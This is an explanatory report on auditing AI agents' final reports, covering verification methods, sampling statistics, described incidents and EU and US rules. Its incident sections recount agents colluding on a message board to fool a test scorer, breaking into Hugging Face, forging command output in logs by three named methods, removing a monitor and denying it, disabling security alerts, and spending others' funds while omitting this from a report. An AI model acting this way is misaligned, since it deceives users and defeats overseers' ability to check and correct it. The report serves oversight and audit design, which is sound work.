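| Method | What it establishes | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the committed weights produced this text, or the tokens the proof covers | the proof software, and whoever linked the commitment to the named model | 41 to 94 times ordinary inference in the newest systems | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active |
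| Hardware attestation | this software was running, and signed this reply if it has been built to do so | the chip makers, the reviewers of the software and whoever has physical access | 3% to 15% less output | 70 billion |
| Recomputation of activations (TOPLOC) | the claimed model read this text | a verifier with the weights | one fast pass over the text, plus 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 32 billion |
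| Recomputation with a shared seed (DiFR) | the claimed model very probably chose these words | a verifier with the weights, and whoever set the seed | one fast pass over the text | about 30 billion |

### A proved computation and a true statement

A perfect proof shows that a particular model produced a particular text from a given input. If the text is "ran all 212 tests, all pass", the proof establishes only that the model wrote those words. Even if the input included test output showing 40 passes, the proof would be just as valid, because a correctly run model can output a false sentence.

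The proof would still let an auditor who could see the whole input rule out an edited reply and a hidden instruction. Some designs, including Wang's, can show the auditor only a hash of the input, and an added instruction would then go unnoticed unless someone could recompute that hash. With the full input, the auditor could conclude that the advertised model was given the figure of 40 and reported 212, so the developer could not blame a reseller.

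More becomes provable if the tool's execution has a proof too. The test program could run on attested hardware, or in a system that produces proofs for ordinary software, though that is also much slower than running the program normally. Write *c* for the command, *s* for the files it ran on and *o* for its output. The second proof shows that

*o* = *T*(*c*, *s*),

where *T* is the machine that runs the command. The auditor then checks that the same *o* appears in the model's next input. Together the proofs establish that this command ran on these files, that it reported 40 passes, and that the model received exactly this result. The auditor no longer has to trust the harness to have recorded the run correctly.

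Someone still has to compare the report with the output, but software could do this if the report had a fixed field for the number of tests. The software could reject any value other than the number in *o*, and the provider could prove that this comparison ran as well. The statement "40 tests passed on this version of the code" would then be proved true, because it describes only the computation.

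Such a proof doesn't establish most of what a user wants to know. A proof of the 40-test run can't show that any of the tests reproduces the bug. It can show that the agent left the tests unedited only if the auditor specified the original test files in advance as part of *s*. The computation for the email to Dana happened on someone else's server, so the auditor would still need a signed receipt from the mail service. The proofs also cover only the steps that somebody submitted for proving, so an agent could have deleted a folder in a step that has no proof.

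The claim "Checked the sample file" falls in between. If the proved input includes the file's contents, the model certainly received them, which is better evidence than a log entry for opening the file. Whether it checked them depends on what the user meant by checking.

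## What have auditors been able to establish from logs?

Auditors of real incidents have used ordinary logs that the developer kept, or records that survived on someone else's server. They have not had service receipts or proofs of computation. There is usually far too much to read. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had about 1,300 session logs from an attack by OpenAI's agents. Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, and one person would need weeks to read a log of that length. Auditors therefore check samples and use language models as reviewers.

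Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves each test run as a log that people can browse and other software can search. Docent, from Transluce, uses language models to search a collection of logs for a behaviour that an auditor describes in ordinary words.

Developers run similar software on their own agents. OpenAI used to focus its chain-of-thought monitoring on its employees' coding agents. It now plans to cover every workload in which a model has tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

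### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 sessions at random, checks every final report against its log and finds no misreport. If a share *p* of all sessions contain one, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

The probability of seeing 3,000 clean sessions falls to 5% when the true rate, *p*, is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the sample size gives this bound for any large, clean sample. A bound of 0.01% would require 30,000 clean sessions.

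The 0.1% bound assumes that the checks catch every misreport in the sample. If a model does the checking and catches 80%, the bound rises to 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%. A service with a million sessions a day could then produce up to 1,250 daily misreports and still be consistent with the clean sample. The best AI reader in the tests by Dai and colleagues caught 49% of altered records. At that rate, the bound would be about 0.2%.

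False alarms are another problem. Suppose 0.5% of sessions contain a misreport, and the reviewer catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of sound sessions. In 10,000 sessions, we would expect the reviewer to flag 40 of the 50 sessions with misreports and about 100 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a misreport | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound sessions | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

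Only 40 of about 140 flags, or 29%, are correct. That is still much better than reading sessions at random, where one in 200 contains a misreport. But a million sessions a day would produce about 14,000 flags, so a developer can page staff only for the most severe ones. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, as it was for that best AI reader, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

The reviewer's 80% catch rate is hard to measure. To find the ten misreports that the reviewer missed, a person would have to search 9,860 unflagged sessions. An auditor can instead plant known misreports and count how many the reviewer catches, but planted misreports may be easier to spot than real ones.

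The bound also applies only to the kind of session in the sample. A model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in some of OpenAI's tests. A clean sample of tests could then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real work. Sampling from real traffic avoids most of this problem, but it needs the developer's cooperation.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare events. If one session in a million goes badly wrong, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including such a session. An auditor who wants to find problems rather than estimate their rate can look where they are likely. In the July attack, agents used an improvised message board, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. Long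 sessions on unsolved tasks would therefore be a good place to start, but the share of misreports found there would not be representative of all sessions.

### How model reviewers go wrong

In the METR investigation, models did most of the reading. For each of twelve behaviours, such as tampering with transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every log in pieces, listed the relevant entries, rated each from 1 to 5 and explained the rating. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators checked what they could, but the write-ups alone came to well over a thousand pages. The review used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per log.

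One search for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack returned ten cases, of which METR judged between three and six to be real. The reviewer also missed, in an early search for deception, that some agents had forged the results of their own commands. The investigators discovered this later and ran a dedicated search, which found 96 logs with forgeries but still missed several, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

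The results also depended on how the question was worded. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of fooling the scorer.

Some errors were in judgement. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to look again, it wrote that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. According to METR, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is a serious fault in an auditor of final reports, because a false report usually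 comes with a plausible explanation in the same log.

A second pass by the same model also catches fewer additional misreports than one might expect. If two reviewers each caught 80% of misreports and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 96%. Two copies of one model would probably catch fewer, because they tend to accept the same excuses. The reviewer here, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model running about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected them. A reviewer from another developer would at least not have shared the agents' training.

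These counts come from a single investigation that had no complete set of right answers, so they can't be turned into a detection rate. They suggest that the 80% and 1% in the illustration would be hard to achieve on logs this complicated. METR also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. They used the server to work out how to cheat, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

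Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July.

| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million entries from the main message board | the earlier board that agents used before 6 July |
| about 1,300 transcripts, with the raw chain of thought | exact times for single actions, and stretches lost when a container was reset |
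| conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | the means to run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| further data, on request | direct access to OpenAI's systems |

The investigators could work around some of the gaps in the logs. The time often appeared incidentally, for example when a command printed the date, and the investigators used these timestamps to estimate when everything in between had occurred. In a test on events with known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though estimates could be off by hours where timestamps were sparse.

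Their most useful check tested whether they had been given a complete record. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators picked 100 board messages at random and had a model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the model found the writers of only three. According to METR, OpenAI later found the writers of six, so the model had missed half of those in the transcripts. OpenAI then ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

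OpenAI responded with about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address. This time the model traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely writer. METR concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the messages, and that it had data on a little over 90% of their activity. With one message in 100 untraced, the 95% upper confidence bound on the untraced share is 4.7%, so the sample alone supports a figure of 95% but not much more.

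The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor with only the first set of transcripts could not have known that about 70% of the activity was missing, and every count in the report would have been wrong.

From the fuller data, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Most seem to have been trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, and fewer were looking for answers. The investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

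A weaker finding is that agents frequently planned how to get past automated security checks but seldom wrote about hiding from people. The evidence about hiding from people comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR cannot rule out that the search missed stronger examples.

The investigators couldn't answer some questions because the data was incomplete. A large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. They also did not carefully examine what agents submitted at the end of their tasks, and some transcripts broke off before that point. So although the case includes more than a thousand logs, we can learn very little from it about whether the agents' final reports were true.

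Other questions stayed open because the agreed scope excluded them: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. Fortune (2026) asked why the visit was limited to six days and why OpenAI had left out the agents' attacks on its own network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks such inquiries need, among other things, the ability to run the models involved and to search the training data. The investigators could do neither.

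OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and says the report discloses any cuts that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor with a right of access would not have had to consider future invitations.

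### The lost message board

The agents had used an earlier message board on the same server. On 4 July their traffic overloaded the server, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy two days later as part of its security response, and told the investigators that this had erased all the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and relied on OpenAI's word that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

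OpenAI's technical report says that the company preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline. The messages may therefore still exist, but the outside investigators did not have them.

The surviving board may have been altered. When OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents already had administrator rights on that server as well and could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks this is unlikely to have happened, because the agents it saw trying to delete messages failed. A hash of the board, sent to an outside party each hour, would have shown whether messages had been changed.

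### Forged results in genuine logs

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated. OpenAI was not running such a check, but because the agents expected one, dozens of them worked on ways to falsify the record, and their methods improved over three days.

1. On 9 July, an agent set up a background process that added false text in front of a command's real output.
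2. Early on 11 July, another agent found a way to suppress the real output altogether.
3. Later that morning, agents learned to replace the command itself, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another.

In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the log shows that it printed "SPOOFTEST" and finished at once. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain forgeries like this.

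The harness recorded exactly what it received, so a signature or a hash chain would have protected the false result from later changes. In the 212-test session, an agent using the third method could have produced a log showing the full test command and 212 passes even though it had run something else. The defence is to run important checks on a machine the agent can't alter.

The investigators could recognise the forgeries because the agents left other traces. Setting up the trick took visible steps, and the agents wrote about it openly in their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read it. All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledge that a good enough forgery might be undetectable from the transcript.

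The two reports disagree on this point. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI provided. Both can be right only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received.

The episode also suggests that telling agents about an audit can lead them to try to falsify their logs. These agents did so because they thought someone would check the logs. A developer can still announce audits, but it should assume that a capable agent will try to manipulate the log.

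### Warnings that nobody followed up

Monitoring might have caught this incident early, as METR concluded about the incidents in its catalogue. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is the developer's own estimate, made with hindsight.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings, so a monitor would have helped only if someone had acted on its alert. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. When the server failed a week later, the leaders of incident response did not know how significant the messages were.

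OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face only after the two companies compared records. Neither could have made the match from its own logs alone. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to an account on a third company's storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own investigation, and its records also contained the address of OpenAI's server and the same storage account.

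### A wiki's edit history

In another case, outside researchers worked without the developer's help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report published on 4 September by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective. They found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and sources with each other.

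A moderator had noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the pages, but the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. This gave them the text of the posts, the names the agents had used and the network addresses behind the edits. The first successful post dates from 24 May.

It was harder to show whose agents they were. More than 3,700 names appear in the history, including "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type any name into a wiki. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which has many other customers. Visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began on 21 June, and most of the editing stopped the next day. This is good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it.

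The wiki's history has no record of the agents' instructions, reasoning or final reports. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers could not establish which test or training task the agents were doing, although the agents seem to have been posting when they were not supposed to be able to write to the internet. An auditor could use the history to refute a final report that claimed "I worked only from public sources". But the auditor would first need to know which session produced each post, and only OpenAI's logs could show that.

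The researchers found smaller numbers of posts on several other sites. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* quotes OpenAI as telling Reuters that its own review had so far found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. Outsiders cannot check this, because they can search only the sites they think of, and only those that keep a history.

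### The test wallet

The third case is much smaller, but it directly concerns a final report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family that had a training task on Sepolia, a public network where programmers test Ethereum blockchain software with tokens that have no monetary value. The model needed tokens but could not get them from the services that give them away.

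The model wrote a script that worked out account addresses from publicly known recovery phrases, which act as master passwords. The script produced 362 addresses, one of which held enough money for the task. In its reasoning, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical, decided that they were in effect abandoned, and spent some of them. Its final report did not mention where the money came from.

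An auditor who checked that report statement by statement might well have passed it, because the model did complete the task. The omission is misleading under the test used earlier, since a user would assume that the agent had obtained the tokens normally and, before accepting the work, would probably want to know that it hadn't. The auditor would have to start from the log to find the problem.

The log made this fairly easy, since it contained the script and the doubts the model wrote down about using the money. Even so, OpenAI did not discover the 26 June event until 25 September, 91 days later. Anyone could also have seen the transfer on the public network, but only as a payment from one account. Without the log, an observer could not have told that an AI agent had made the payment or that the owner had not agreed to it.

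### Keeping the right records for long enough

The table compares the three cases. The second column shows the time from the first known event of each kind to the developer's first known discovery of it. For the wiki, it shows the time to the first visits from the developer's network instead.

| Case | Delay | Records that settled the main facts | Who held them | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
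| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days | transcripts, the message board and the victim's own records | OpenAI and Hugging Face | most of what agents did before 6 July; whether final reports were true |
| Posts on the wiki | 28 days | the site's edit history | the wiki | which sessions the posts came from |
| Test wallet | 91 days | the session's log | OpenAI | whether similar cases had gone unnoticed |

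A developer that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had nothing left to examine in the wallet case. Keeping full logs for longer is expensive and bad for users' privacy, so a developer might keep them for a few months and only hashes and counts after that. But hashes would not have revealed the wallet, because someone had to read what the agent did to find it, and nothing in the agent's report suggested a problem.

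Access varied even more than retention. The METR team could see the agents' reasoning because OpenAI had invited them in, but they saw only what OpenAI chose to collect. The wiki researchers needed no invitation and could publish what they liked, but they couldn't see the agents' reasoning. Each group would have learned much from the other's kind of record.

It is currently difficult to match a website post or a network payment to the agent session that produced it, because neither carries anything that identifies the session. The harness or a gateway could attach a random identifier to every outside request, and the developer could keep a private list matching identifiers to sessions. A site owner who found a strange edit could then use its identifier to ask the developer for the session's log. The harness or gateway would have to add the identifier because an agent that was breaking its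 rules would have a reason to leave it off.

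## What do laws, standards and developers' own rules require?

The investigators could read the logs of OpenAI's agents because the company had kept the logs and invited outsiders to examine them. A rule could require either step, but neither would by itself make an agent's final report true.

Duties of honesty, record-keeping, access and proof are easy to confuse. In the 212-test session, a duty of honesty would forbid the agent from claiming it ran 212 tests when it ran 40. A duty to keep logs would require the company to store the record of the test run, a duty of access would require it to show that record to an outsider, and a duty of proof would require it to demonstrate that the agent's report was true. A company can meet or fail its duty to keep logs whether or not its agent is honest.

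| Rule | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | logs of high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and marking AI-generated content | binding since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | a yearly outside audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans | binding, with audits from January 2028 |
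| White House accord | internal controls and an outside auditor | voluntary |
| US agencies' practices for control incidents | precautions such as a monitored gateway | voluntary |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | honest behaviour by the model | the companies' own rules |

None of these rules imposes a duty of proof.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules,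 such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The logs must record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications to the system, and events that the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) needs for monitoring. Only logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist, have required minimum contents, which include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

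Suppose an agent screens 300 job applications and reports that it read them all. The provider could reasonably decide that an unread application is a risk to the applicant's rights, and so log every file the agent opens. But because the article doesn't list file access, a provider could also argue that a record of the final rankings is enough.

A coding assistant will usually fall outside these rules, because a system's use determines whether the Act treats it as high-risk. The Act does not mention agents by name. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". That is fair for the agents it describes, such as those that score credit applications, but would be wrong for the agent in the 212-test session.

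The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Help Net Security gives the same minimum for providers under Article 19. Six months would have been long enough to preserve the log in the test-wallet case, which OpenAI discovered after 91 days, but these rules would not have covered that case because it was a training task.

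Article 50 applies to many more systems but has little bearing on final reports. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must ensure people are told at the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images and sound, though source code is exempt. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An agent that identified itself as an AI and marked its report correctly could still falsely write "all 212 tests pass" without breaching Article 50.

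### Does the Act demand cryptographic records?

Some companies that sell logging products think the Act requires tamper-evident logs. AgentLair (2026), for example, argues that its provisions together describe an audit trail that is "automatic, independent, and cryptographically tamper-evident". The Act's text supports only "automatic". *Article 12* doesn't mention hashes or signatures, and it doesn't require changes to a log to be detectable.

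AgentLair infers that the logs must come from something other than the deployer's own systems, because deployers have a duty to keep logs that the system has "automatically generated". But a deployer's own server can generate logs automatically. The duty also covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which implies that deployers will hold some of them. AgentLair cites Article 26(5), which covers monitoring, but the duty to keep logs is in Article 26(6).

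Other vendors read the text more accurately. OriginStamp acknowledges that the Act requires logging but doesn't require the logs to be tamper-proof. The Help Net Security article, whose author is building a product that signs agents' logs, also concedes that "tamper-proof" isn't in Article 12, but argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed.

This goes too far, because ordinary logs settled the main facts about the attack on Hugging Face and the test wallet. OpenAI kept those logs and they counted against it, so there was little reason to suspect that it had invented the damaging parts. An unsigned log is much weaker evidence when it clears the company that kept it. A developer that expects to defend its agents' reports would therefore be wise to make its logs tamper-evident, even though the Act does not require it.

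### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could add detail that the Act lacks. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Two standards on logging are in preparation, but neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in the last stages of production, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) requires logs to represent events accurately, but it leaves each organisation to identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. The draft lists checking the log for tampering among the steps that logging "can" include, so the check is optional. The European edition is planned for June 2027.

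CEN, the European standards body, is also drafting a companion standard, planned for May 2027. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was operating, in enough detail to verify that it was the version placed on the market and was working as intended. An authority could verify both for the hiring agent and still not know whether it had read all 300 applications.

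Parts of the companion draft would still help an auditor of final reports. It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, which could include a test that was never run. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep its logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much broader than the absence of later changes. A company that claims "log integrity" should therefore explain which meaning it intends.

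Neither standard will necessarily settle what Article 12 covers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair. Article 12 doesn't clearly require records of how people and AI delegate, oversee and repair work. Such records would help an auditor, who can't compare the assistant's final report with the log unless someone has kept the report, and can't tell what harm the report did without knowing what the user approved after reading it.

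### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York already had laws on transparency, safety and reporting but did not require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

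Illinois's audit requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

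The audits examine whether a developer complies with its own "frontier AI framework", a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company among the plan's subjects. A developer whose agents often exaggerated their test runs could pass the audit. But if the developer had promised in its plan to monitor agents for deception, the auditor could check whether it had done so, probably by looking at some logs.

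The law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. These rules would put an auditor in a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI, where access depended on an invitation. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

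Two California bills, as written in 2025, deal with AI auditors. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Neither text would require developers to have their agents' reports checked.

### Voluntary measures in the United States

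On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company would not break the law by refusing to show its auditor any agent logs.

On 16 October three US bodies published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of what the government calls "super intelligence" (SI). The bodies were a centre at the standards agency NIST, a security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Vanguard USA reports that they define an SI control incident as agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of human oversight.

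A few days later, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that show what this definition probably covers. In one, an agent, GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitoring component and then denied it. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent used an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team as a reason to switch off automatic security alerts. Both agents weakened a means of oversight, so both cases appear to fit. Astra's denial alone would be harder to classify, because the definition is about actions. An agent that did nothing more than falsely claim to have run 172 tests would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

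The agencies also recommend testing controls before relying on them and routing agents' permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. Such a gateway could produce the receipts an auditor needs, although the operator would still control it.

A Senate bill introduced on 29 September, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report, within 72 hours, security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. Few false final reports would meet that threshold. In late October the bill was still before the Armed Services Committee.

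### What developers ask of their own models

The clearest rules about final reports come from developers. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should be open about what it did and did not do, particularly where the user might be surprised. After a potentially harmful action, such as changing files or sending an email, the model should report what it did and why, so that the user can check it. By default, the Model Spec also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if it would materially change the user's understanding.

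Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. It also rules out creating a false impression with statements that are technically true. For example, an agent that ran only some of the tests would break this rule by reporting "Fixed the bug, tests pass" if it knew the user would assume it had run them all.

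These documents forbid most of the deliberate misreports described so far, including not saying where the test wallet's money came from. But they describe the behavior the companies are training for, and a user can't tell from them whether a given model behaves that way. The system cards provide some evidence, though the companies choose the tests and do most of the grading themselves. Neither company publishes an audited rate of false final reports in ordinary use.

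The companies also decide which individual failures to disclose. OpenAI did not announce its agents' activity on the German wiki when it found out. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be reported in documents such as system cards. It said it had handled the break-in at Hugging Face through its normal process for security incidents. It acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that is not a security incident.

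On 5 September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish a framework for such disclosures "in the coming weeks". The two monitoring incidents it disclosed in October show that it was willing to publish embarrassing cases, but outsiders can't tell how many others it left out. A useful framework would have to specify which kinds of behaviour OpenAI will report and how soon. It should include misreports that caused no breach, because under a rule limited to breaches the test wallet case might never have come to light.

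### How much should an auditor see?

Auditors with black-box access can only send a model queries and read its replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. Queries can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss failures that appear in unusual conditions. Auditors also learn little from them about why a failure occurred or whether a repair removed its cause. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have both white-box access, which includes a model's weights and activations, and information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

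The evidence on lie detectors partly supports Casper and colleagues, since probes need a model's activations. But the probes' failures show that white-box access doesn't guarantee the right answer. For checking a particular final report, the log matters more than the weights. Figuera presents receipts signed by outside services as one way to address the broader problem Casper and colleagues raise, since a receipt gives the auditor evidence about what happened that no query to the model could supply.

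Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Logs contain users' emails, files and medical questions, which those users have usually not agreed to let an auditor read. Weights, prompts and training methods are trade secrets. Stolen weights could let someone run a dangerous model without its safeguards, and the logs of a cyberattack may show how to repeat it.

Casper and colleagues reply that developers can reduce these risks without limiting auditors to queries. An auditor can test the weights through an interface that never releases them, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The METR investigation used the second approach, though OpenAI kept considerable control over what the investigators could see and publish.

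Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if the public doesn't need the same access as the auditor. An auditor may have to read Dana's email to find out whether the agent sent the right attachment, while the public needs only the verdict and an account of how the auditor reached it. Illinois takes this approach by requiring a redacted report. However, a company could misuse redaction to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. The auditor should at least be free to state publicly that a redaction affects the conclusions, as METR was.

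### Hashes and the right to erasure

A developer can also publish hashes of its logs and withhold the contents until an auditor needs them. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes a log format based on this principle, with hashes of inputs and outputs instead of raw personal data.

As with short test commands, though, someone could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. Anyone with her company's staff directory could find Dana's address this way. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number *r* to the message *m* before hashing:

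*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*).

The log's hash chain then covers *c*, while *r* and *m* stay in separate storage. Someone who guesses the address or even the whole message can't test the guess without *r*. An auditor who receives *r* and *m* can check them against *c* immediately.

This design also lets the operator delete personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Removing Dana's email from an ordinary hash chain would make the chain fail its checks. With the random number, the operator can delete *r* and *m* but keep *c*, so the chain still verifies and *c* no longer reveals anything about the message. If the auditor or a backup has kept a copy of *r*, someone could still use *c* to confirm a guess about the message. The remaining entry may also show when the user wrote to somebody.

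Another way to delete contents from a log that nobody can change is to encrypt the entry and later destroy the key, which makes the entry unreadable. This works well in the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, which can give each entry its own key. It works less well for Figuera's receipts, which are all encrypted to a single key held by the agent's owner. Destroying that key to erase one receipt about Dana would erase all the others too. The encrypted text would also stay in a public log, where anyone with a copy of the key could read it years later.

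The law doesn't clearly determine whether erasure or retention takes priority. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR makes an exception to erasure where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. Because each law has an exception for the other, a deployer that receives an erasure request in the fourth month may need a lawyer or a regulator to decide which takes priority. Deployers can avoid some of these conflicts by logging less personal data.

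Erasure also gives a dishonest operator an excuse to remove evidence. The remaining hash at least shows that an entry once had contents. The operator could add a signed record of who requested the deletion and when, so that an auditor can tell a privacy request from an attempt to hide evidence. Even after an honest deletion, an auditor can no longer determine whether any statement that depended on the deleted contents was true.

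The harness could compare the final report with the log as soon as the session ends and keep a signed list of verdicts, such as "40 of 212 tests run", even after the personal data is deleted. The list would cover only what someone thought to check at the time, so it would not have helped with the test wallet.
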